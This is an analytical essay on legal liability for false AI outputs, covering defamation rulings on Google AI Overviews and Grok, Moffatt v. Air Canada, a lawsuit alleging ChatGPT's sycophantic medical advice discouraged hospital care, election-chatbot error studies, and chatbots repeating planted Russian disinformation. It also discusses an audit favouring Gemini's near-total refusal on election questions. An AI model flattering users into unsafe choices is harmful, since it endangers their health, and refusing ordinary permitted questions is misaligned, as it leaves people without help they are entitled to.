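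The Munich judges asked what an ordinary person would understand from a search page, whereas Judge Cason had assumed a reader as well informed as Riehl. They did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would protect Google, because Google had put its further explanations behind a three-dot menu. Their reasoning suggests that a warning would not help much, though, since they held that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it.

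### Sorting facts from opinions

German courts class a statement as factual if evidence can show whether it is true, a standard close to the verifiability test. Most of the disputed claims met this standard, including the alleged connection with other companies and failure to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. When a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the speaker has to show that it is true. Google pointed to negative customer reviews, but the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof.

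The judges treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when they are harsh or badly argued, but this one rested mainly on the false connection. The judges also gave it less weight as free speech because an algorithm had produced it and no person held it as a conviction. They regarded AI search as mainly a commercial activity. In both this ruling and the one against Character.AI, the absence of a human speaker weakened the company's defence.

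The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt collector. The judges found this not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they had not. The second was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. The judges refused to ban this statement because, they said, it appeared in neither Overview and was at most a reader's inference. This is puzzling, because the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

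### Stopping a claim and paying for it

An injunction is an order about future conduct. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, whoever causes an unlawful interference must stop it, and the Munich judges stated that fault is irrelevant to this duty. Damages compensate for past harm, and section 823 generally allows them only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. The publishers sought only an injunction, so the court never decided whether Google had been careless. The publishers also didn't have to show how many people had seen the Overviews, because records of the searches were enough.

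If the plaintiffs now sued for lost sales, they would need evidence of fault. For the text of 20 January, they would have to show that a reasonable company would have caught the error before anyone complained. Their case would be stronger for the text of 10 February, because Google had received their complaint by then, but Google could answer that eight days was too little time to act.

Fault would also matter if Google broke the order. The court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but German courts punish only culpable breaches. Google would be in a much better position if it had installed a serious filter that missed a claim than if it had installed no filter.

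The conflict with American law is therefore smaller than headlines about Google's "liability" suggest. Walters wanted damages, and Cason refused to award them without proof of fault. A German court could order OpenAI to stop repeating the accusation against him and still deny him compensation because OpenAI had not been negligent.

The publishers would probably still not have won this order in the United States, where judges are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial. An American plaintiff also usually has to prove that a statement is false, at least on matters of public concern, while in Munich Google had to show that the damaging claims were true.

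The main reason for requiring fault, to avoid silencing honest critics, is also weaker when nobody asks for money, because an order to stop repeating a falsehood burdens an honest speaker far less than damages would. But such an order also does less for the victim. It would not have brought back Wolf River's $150,000 contract, and it covers only the listed claims, so the publishers might have to return to court over the next false one.

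Some chilling effect is still possible. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage companies to remove too much. The safest way for Google to comply may be to show no Overviews about the publishers at all, which would also exclude summaries of genuine customer complaints. But the links to those complaints would remain, which limits the loss.

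### What other German courts have decided

German judges had considered an AI Overview before. In 2025, a group of plastic surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court for an injunction over a summary on penis enlargement. It described surgeons as severing the part of the penis hidden inside the body and moving it outside, when they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The surgeons sued under competition law, arguing that Google was abusing its dominant position by deterring their patients.

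On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt court rejected the application. The judges thought it entirely possible that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. However, PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that they found this summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, since the bullet points that followed explained that the operation loosens the ligaments. The Munich court's approach is compatible with this, because readers in the Frankfurt case could find the correction a few lines further down, while readers in the Munich case would have had to leave the Overview and search the linked pages for a connection that wasn't there.

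According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt judges left open whether the Overview was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information, but they doubted Google's claim that it could not influence the output.

Less than two weeks later, the Hamburg Regional Court was more direct in a case about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 6 August 2025, Grok's X account had replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, with a "high share" of its money supposedly coming from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence.

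In its order of 23 September (LG Hamburg, 2025), the court banned the claim and held that AI authorship made no difference, because xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on the account. The judges also thought that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because the chatbot described them as based on facts. The order is a clear but thin precedent for attribution, because its reasoning is a few short paragraphs long, the court held no oral hearing, and nobody contested the facts.

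German courts agree less than Vetrugno suggests. Vetrugno sees them converging on the view that companies must answer for what their systems generate, and also cites a May 2026 ruling from the higher regional court in Hamm, based on unfair-competition law. But on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand such summaries as information from other websites, and that the search company provides only the technical framework. The Berlin and Munich rulings are compatible because they address different questions: whether a summary is Google's commercial communication, and whether Google must stop a false accusation. However, the two courts disagree about how users understand these summaries.

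### Google's appeal

Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal. In a statement quoted by Foo, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how Overviews work in general, and that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate. The order is narrow, since it bans listed claims about two companies, but the judges' reasoning would apply to almost any Overview. A low error rate is no defence to this kind of injunction, although it could help Google show reasonable care in a claim for damages.

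No appeal ruling had been reported by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* tracker listed the injunction as in force in July. If the appeal goes ahead, it can only reach the higher regional court, because German procedure does not allow interim injunction cases to be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice may decide the underlying question sooner through the Hamm case, in which the judges allowed a further appeal.

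## Air Canada's chatbot and wrong medical answers

Mark Walters and the Munich publishers sued over what AI systems told other people about them. A false answer can also harm the person who asked for it, if they act on it. Defamation law doesn't cover this harm, so actual malice and the rules on public figures don't apply. In common-law countries the natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, meaning that someone carelessly gave false information to a person who reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result.

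### A refund Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the lower fare within a week and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

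The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) wrote that Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and the airline's own policy page showed that the answer was wrong. Rivers found the reliance reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

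Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been odd even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

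Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give damages of C$670.88. He made two slips in addition, of C$10 each, and both favoured the airline.)

The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Nobody gave evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. Those are good reasons for calling Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but they are little evidence of how much care the airline took. In practice Air Canada lost because the answer was wrong and it didn't explain its precautions, whereas Walters lost because he offered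 no evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Rivers's approach is easier to defend for a refund policy than for general knowledge, because the airline wrote the policy and could easily have compared the chatbot's answers with it.

It isn't clear that this was a model error. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. An employee may have written a bad script. Rivers did not need to know, because under his reasoning a company owes its customers the same care either way. The number of customers misled didn't matter either, because one was enough.

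The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries little authority. In a message to a mailing list of law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

### What a Florida pastor alleges

Moffatt lost a few hundred dollars, but Scott Winters, a former pastor, says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him. Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His claims include negligence and practising medicine without a licence.

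So far these are only allegations. His lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, says that over months of conversations ChatGPT, running OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, misdiagnosed his symptoms, advised him against going to hospital and appealed to his faith. One message in the complaint, quoted by FindLaw, praised his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery". He then had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot blocks an artery in the lung. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. No ruling had been reported by December 2026.

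If the chat logs match the complaint, Winters can easily show what ChatGPT wrote, and doctors can testify about whether it was wrong. Causation will be harder to prove. Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which suggests the advice delayed his treatment. One of his doctors allegedly blamed the long rest in the recliner, which suggests the advice helped cause the clot. Both could be partly true, but OpenAI's lawyers will want to know when the resting began and whether he would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT.

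Winters may have a stronger negligence case than Walters had. His lawyers describe the model as sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with the user. A developer can test for that tendency before releasing a model, and an expert can compare OpenAI's response to it with that of other developers. The reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor will also be less persuasive if, as his lawyers allege, OpenAI promoted it as a source of medical information.

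### Errors in Google's health summaries

Errors in Google's AI Overviews are better documented, though by journalists and charities rather than a court. The *Guardian* found an Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists called the opposite of standard advice. In Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK says patients who followed it might not get enough calories and could become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery that might save their lives.

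Other Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with worrying results might have thought they were healthy. In January 2026 Google removed the Overviews for two of these searches. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that rewording the question, for example to "lft reference range", still produced a summary at first but no longer did some hours later. Google still let users put the same question to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that Google declined to discuss individual removals but confirmed that it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

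A verifiability test would catch the cancer advice, which doctors can check against established guidance, but it might miss the liver summaries, because a range can be correct for some patients and mislead others.

Google also says that Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

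### Why a mushroom guide was not a defective product

To win on negligence, Winters will have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Product liability is usually easier for an injured person, because the maker of a defective product is strictly liable for injuries, however careful it was. American courts have generally refused to extend strict liability to information, and the best-known case concerned a book about mushrooms.

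In 1988 two enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book was misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. Sneed (1991), in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, wrote the opinion of the federal appeals court that rejected their claims. (The similarity to the pastor's name is a coincidence.)

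Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He worried that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury that followed, even when they had done nothing wrong. He conceded that strict liability also discourages some inventions, but he thought losing ideas would be worse. The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed did not think courts could draw that line because so many ideas are closely tied to action.

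He also held that Putnam had no duty to check the book's contents. This part of the ruling helps OpenAI less. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book, whereas OpenAI's own software composed the answers Winters complains about.

The plaintiffs' best argument compared the book to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use one. He added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count as a product. Both sides could therefore cite him in a chatbot case. An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs resembles the compass, while a general chatbot that discusses mushrooms is closer to the encyclopedia. However, the judge in the Character.AI case was willing to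 treat a companion chatbot as a product. Sneed's ruling doesn't bind the court hearing the pastor's case, because it is a federal court's reading of California law and Winters sued in a state court.

### The new EU directive and the harms it leaves out

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems that people use online or for free. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so courts may have to decide when a frequently updated chatbot has become a new product.

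The answer for information is less clear. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The rules would therefore not cover an electronic edition of the mushroom guide. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. An injured user could reply that no file contained the answer until the software ran, and that the same recital recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Recital 32 also supports the user, because it would keep manufacturers liable for harm caused by products they design to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour. The binding articles list software as a product and contain no exception for information. The user's reading seems slightly better when advice leads to physical injury, but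 courts have not yet considered it.

Even then, the directive gives a right to compensation only to individuals, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Recital 24 says that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

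| What the false information led to | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A customer pays too much for a flight, like Moffatt | Outside, as a purely financial loss |
| A company loses contracts, like Wolf River | Outside, because only natural persons can claim |
| A false accusation damages someone's reputation | Outside, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A voter misses a deadline | Outside, because a lost vote is not on the list |
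| A reader falls ill after following an e-book | A listed injury, but recital 13 excludes the book's content |
| A user falls ill after following a chatbot's advice | A listed injury; unsettled whether the advice counts as software or information |

Lost earnings count when they result from a listed injury, but not on their own. Similarly, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand to act for customers has to pay for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

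People whose losses aren't covered can still sue under national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A replacement seems unlikely soon, because lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

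For injuries that are covered, disclaimers would help a company less than they helped OpenAI in Walters. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The injured person must still show that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, although courts can presume either point when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It is unclear whether the "defect" would be one dangerous answer or a system that gives too many of them. If one answer is enough, a developer could be liable for a very rare error, whereas a good safety record would be a real defence if courts judge the system as a whole.

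### Does intent matter when people rely on advice for their safety?

Policy should not distinguish between AI error and deliberate disinformation for compensation. False reassurance about a blood clot is equally dangerous whether it comes from a model error or a malicious stranger, and claims for careless advice have never required an intent to mislead. Intent does matter for punishment. Someone who planted false advice about poisonous mushrooms for chatbots to find might deserve prison, while a developer whose model copied it usually would not.

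If policy ignores intent, it must still choose between negligence and strict liability. The objection that useful answers would disappear applies mainly to strict liability. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) describes what people could lose, including plain explanations at any hour and help for those who struggle with language or literacy. If a chatbot correctly sent a thousand people with chest pain to hospital and wrongly reassured one, a strictly liable developer would pay for the one injury and receive nothing for the thousand people it helped. The developer might stop the chatbot from answering such questions even though its answers did far more good than harm. This is more plausible because bad publicity was enough to make Google withdraw the liver summaries.

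Losing an answer isn't always bad, though. People who search for liver test ranges can still read the linked pages, and a misleading summary may be worse than none. Developers can also make answers more cautious instead of removing them. But a chatbot that sends everyone with a sore leg to hospital wastes doctors' time and leads users to ignore it. Injured patients sue over false reassurance much more often than people would over an unnecessary trip to hospital, so strict liability would probably make developers too cautious.

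The objection is therefore fairly strong for general-purpose chatbots but weaker for products sold specifically for health advice. Negligence suits general-purpose chatbots better, with more care expected when a wrong answer could injure someone. For health products, Sneed himself allowed liability without fault where someone has taken on "a special undertaking or responsibility", and a company that invites patients to rely on a health tool has arguably done so. Such tools still need scrutiny. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in which Google's specialised agent outperformed its general model on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

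Negligence is often hard to prove because injured people cannot find out what the company did. Menczer points out that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. When Air Canada did not provide evidence, Rivers held that against the company. The EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if they don't. Courts could use either method in a negligence case without making developers pay for every error, but would also need a benchmark for reasonable care. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other British charities in asking the government to set safety standards for AI health information and monitor its effects on patients.

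## A cloned Biden call and wrong ballot deadlines

False information about an election can keep people from voting, and no later payment can restore a lost vote. Two events in 2024 created that risk. In January the political consultant Steve Kramer organised the New Hampshire phone calls that imitated President Biden. In July Grok gave users the false information that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. Kramer faced a $6 million fine, a criminal trial and a civil judgment, while X, the social media platform that offered Grok, received a letter.

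### How Kramer made the call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. A street magician he knew produced the voice with commercial software for $150. Kramer chose the number that would appear on people's phones, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls.

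The message urged people to "save your vote for the November election". The FCC read this as a false claim that nobody could vote in both elections, though a listener could also have taken it as bad tactical advice. The voice and the phone number were the most clearly false parts of the call.

Other people began correcting the message within hours. Confused recipients called the number shown on their phones, and its owner spent that evening and the next day telling as many people as possible that the call was fake. On Monday the press covered it and the White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded it. Kramer texted the magician a link to an article, along with the word "shhhhhhh". Kramer admitted his role five weeks after the calls, once the magician had gone public.

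Kramer then said he made the calls to show that AI needed regulation, and compared himself to someone who sneaks through airport security to reveal its flaws. Even if that was his motive, he meant thousands of people to believe they were hearing from the president.

### The fine, the trial and the civil judgment

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC did not have to show that the call fooled anyone. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious.

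New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge, even though he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Prosecutors had argued that the message suggested voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). The vague wording may have helped Kramer, but juries don't give reasons for their verdicts.

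The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan civic group, and three people who received the call had also sued Kramer. All three recipients had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. Kramer never appeared in court, so the magistrate judge treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they required less proof and rested on different statutes.

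| Law in the civil case | What Kramer did | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Played an artificial voice to people who had not agreed to it | None, though knowing or wilful violations can triple the damages |
| New Hampshire law on prerecorded political messages | Left out who sent the message and who paid for it | None, with a similar increase |
| New Hampshire law on the origin of political calls | Posed as Biden and displayed a false number | Knowledge |
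| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Tried to intimidate or coerce people into not voting | The court relied on an attempt, which implies a purpose |

Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal telephone law and $2,000 under the two state laws. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation in November 2025, according to The Center Square, a news service. The League of Women Voters says the judgment also bars Kramer from running similar calls anywhere in the United States.

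Two of the four laws in the civil case would therefore have applied even if the consultant had sincerely believed the script. Under those two, his intent only increased the penalties. The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, the phone company that first put some of the calls on the network, for breaking the agency's rules on verifying caller ID. The FCC did not have to show that Lingo wanted to mislead voters. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

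### Grok's ten days of wrong answers

Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, Grok was answering that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states", followed by a list that included Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. In a letter to Elon Musk, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), the chief election officials of five states wrote that this was false for all nine states on the list.

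The deadlines were for changing the candidates on the ballot, not for registering or voting. CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* describes the error as a claim that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot in several battleground states. This made it a less direct threat to voting than a call urging people to stay at home. A Harris supporter might still have given up on voting, or someone might have taken "ballot deadline" to mean their own deadline. But the claim was much easier to disprove than anything in Kramer's script. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Pennsylvania had until 27 August to give its counties the candidates' names.

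Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it displayed a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But people copied the false deadlines into posts on several platforms. The officials estimated that these posts reached millions of people, though they didn't explain the estimate in their letter. Even if it was a hundred times too high, the false deadlines would still have reached more people than Kramer's calls did.

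Nothing suggests that anyone at X wanted Grok to make the mistake. X corrected it on 31 July, ten days after it first appeared. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretary Simon Joins Four Secretaries of State in Letter to X Corporation* (2024) alleges that X delayed the correction after learning the information was false, but does not say when X found out. If that is right, X could no longer call the error innocent, but the delay had no legal consequence.

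The officials' letter, dated 5 August, came after the correction. They asked X to send election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, as ChatGPT already did. They cited no law and threatened no penalty. Later that month, Grok began showing a link to Vote.gov before its answers on elections. The officials thanked X, although they had requested a different site. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, notes that the change did not appear to address Grok's image generator, which people were using to make fake pictures of the candidates.

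None of the laws used against Kramer would have covered Grok's answer. Most apply to phone calls or prerecorded messages, and the answer was text on a screen. Section 11(b) isn't limited to phones, but a wrong date doesn't intimidate anyone. The negligence claim that got Jake Moffatt a refund from Air Canada wouldn't fit well either, because a voter who stays home loses no money.

The faked Biden call was therefore publicly corrected within a day, while Grok's honest mistake about ballot deadlines lasted ten days. The comparison is a little unfair to X, because New Hampshire voters had less than two days to learn that the call was fake, while the election affected by Grok's error was more than three months away.

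### Why American law protects many election falsehoods

A state could pass a law against false election information, but it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law that made such lies a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Four justices reasoned that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and one other justice, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He wrote that laws against falsehood usually require proof of a specific harm or of some benefit to the liar.

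After *Alvarez*, punishing false speech often requires intent, but intent alone is rarely enough. Fraud, for example, requires a knowing falsehood and a victim who relies on it and suffers a loss. If the government usually can't punish a harmless lie, it has even less room to punish a harmless mistake. The risk of silencing honest speakers is especially serious in elections, because the officials who enforce the law may want one side to win.

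California tested these limits after Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", made a video in which an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September 2024 signed two laws on election deepfakes. One, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and video that was likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election, and let anyone who received such material sue. The law allowed satire only if it carried a prominent disclaimer.

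Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in August 2025. His opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) accepts that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections and mentions the Biden calls as a real example of the danger. California had defended the law as a response to falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters, but Mendez replied that under *Alvarez* such intent is not enough. The law required no proof that anyone had relied on the content or suffered harm, and it punished deepfakes that hurt candidates but not those that flattered them.

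Mendez also thought the state had better options, such as covering only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, or only statements that are "demonstrably false like the time, date, place, or manner of voting". The second option, a verifiability test, would cover a false polling date, but Grok's answer about candidates' deadlines would be a borderline case. Mendez also proposed fact-checking as an alternative, relying on an expert who named Grok as one of the tools already doing it. The expert had a point about speed, but Grok was wrong about nine states' ballots for ten days, so its fact-checking is a poor reason to have no other rule.

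The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez held that the law was overridden by Section 230, which gives platforms immunity for content supplied by users. The U.S. District Court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble. California appealed in September 2025. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, the two sides filed their briefs on AB 2655 in January and March 2026. No appeal ruling had been reported by December 2026, and both of Mendez's orders remained in place.

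Neither California law would have covered Grok's mistake. AB 2839 applied to audio and video that someone had intentionally created or altered, and AB 2655 also targeted deepfakes. Both laws were aimed at people like Kramer, whom other laws already covered.

### How often chatbots get voting information wrong

Chatbots were still giving some wrong answers about voting two years later. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state election officials, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI routine voter questions. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In a second round in early 2026, neither gave an answer with a verifiable factual error, but many of the accurate answers were incomplete, and the products did not consistently direct people to their state's election website.

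A less reassuring study from October 2026, just before the midterms, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran it for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's reporting of the results. Of the answers on how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

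Both studies tested ChatGPT, and they found no errors in the first half of the year and errors in about a tenth of its answers in October. The October study also counted outdated information and may have asked harder questions, so the difference doesn't prove that ChatGPT got worse. But a clean result in spring is weak evidence of accuracy in October, when deadlines are close and more people are asking. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used a better design for this problem. It repeated a fixed set of questions through the campaign, so researchers could see how answers changed when companies updated their models or safeguards.

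Other results vary even more. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%, though that rate was not typical. The October study is the most useful for policy because it separates errors that could make someone lose their vote from other errors.

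Companies can avoid errors by having their chatbots refuse to answer. In a European audit, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections. ChatGPT answered most of them, but wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when Belgium and others do. The auditors preferred Gemini's approach for critical topics unless companies have other effective safeguards. Refusal is safer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where to vote. Grok's fix, an official link followed by an answer, sacrifices much less helpfulness.

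### Does equal harm call for equal rules?

At the error rate in the October study, a little over 160,000 questions would produce as many potentially misleading answers as Kramer made calls. Chatbots probably receive far more. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

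Chatbot errors are less likely than deliberate disinformation to change who wins an election, though, because they are scattered across states, topics and parties. Kramer aimed one message at one party's likely voters just before one contest. But a voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong date is harmed equally whether the date came from a consultant or a chatbot.

Nobody has identified a voter whom either event kept from voting, and the voters who sued Kramer all cast their ballots. This is the best argument for treating him more harshly, because people can deserve punishment for trying to do harm even when they fail, while an honest mistake that harms nobody gives the state nothing to punish. Heavy fines for mistakes would also push companies towards Gemini's near-total silence. A duty to correct would have been useless against Kramer, who was hiding and wanted people to believe the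 call.

Such a duty would work much better against X, which could change Grok's answers and had no reason to want them wrong. Equal harm therefore justifies the same duty to correct, but not the same punishment. An election official would notify the company of a specific false statement about voting, and the company would have to fix it or face a penalty. American courts might also be more likely to uphold this than a penalty for the original mistake, because a company that repeats a false date after notice does so knowingly. They might still strike it down, since *Alvarez* protects some deliberate falsehoods too. The state would have to show that false voting dates do the kind of specific harm Breyer had in mind.

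Officials could abuse this power. A partisan secretary of state might demand "corrections" to accurate but unwelcome claims about an election. Limiting the duty to dates, places and eligibility rules in published election law would reduce this risk. Companies should also be able to challenge a notice in court.

The time allowed for a correction should shrink as voting approaches, perhaps to a few hours in the final days. Taking ten days was slow but tolerable in July, but in the last week of October the correction would have come after the election. Companies could also send the right answer to users who had received the wrong one, though this wouldn't reach people who had only seen a screenshot.

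Even a fast correction comes too late for someone who has already missed a deadline, so companies should have some duties that apply before anyone complains, such as linking to official sites and retesting their chatbots shortly before each election. The FCC's case against Lingo is a useful precedent because the agency held the company to a standard of care regardless of its intent. The case also avoided most of the free-speech problem because the rule covered how the company verified calls, not what callers said.

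## The Pravda network, where deliberate falsehood becomes model error

A single falsehood can be both a lie, like Steve Kramer's robocall, and a mistake, like Grok's list of ballot deadlines. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military replied that it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated the story as fact anyway. Whoever invented the instructor presumably meant to deceive people, but nobody at the chatbot companies did.

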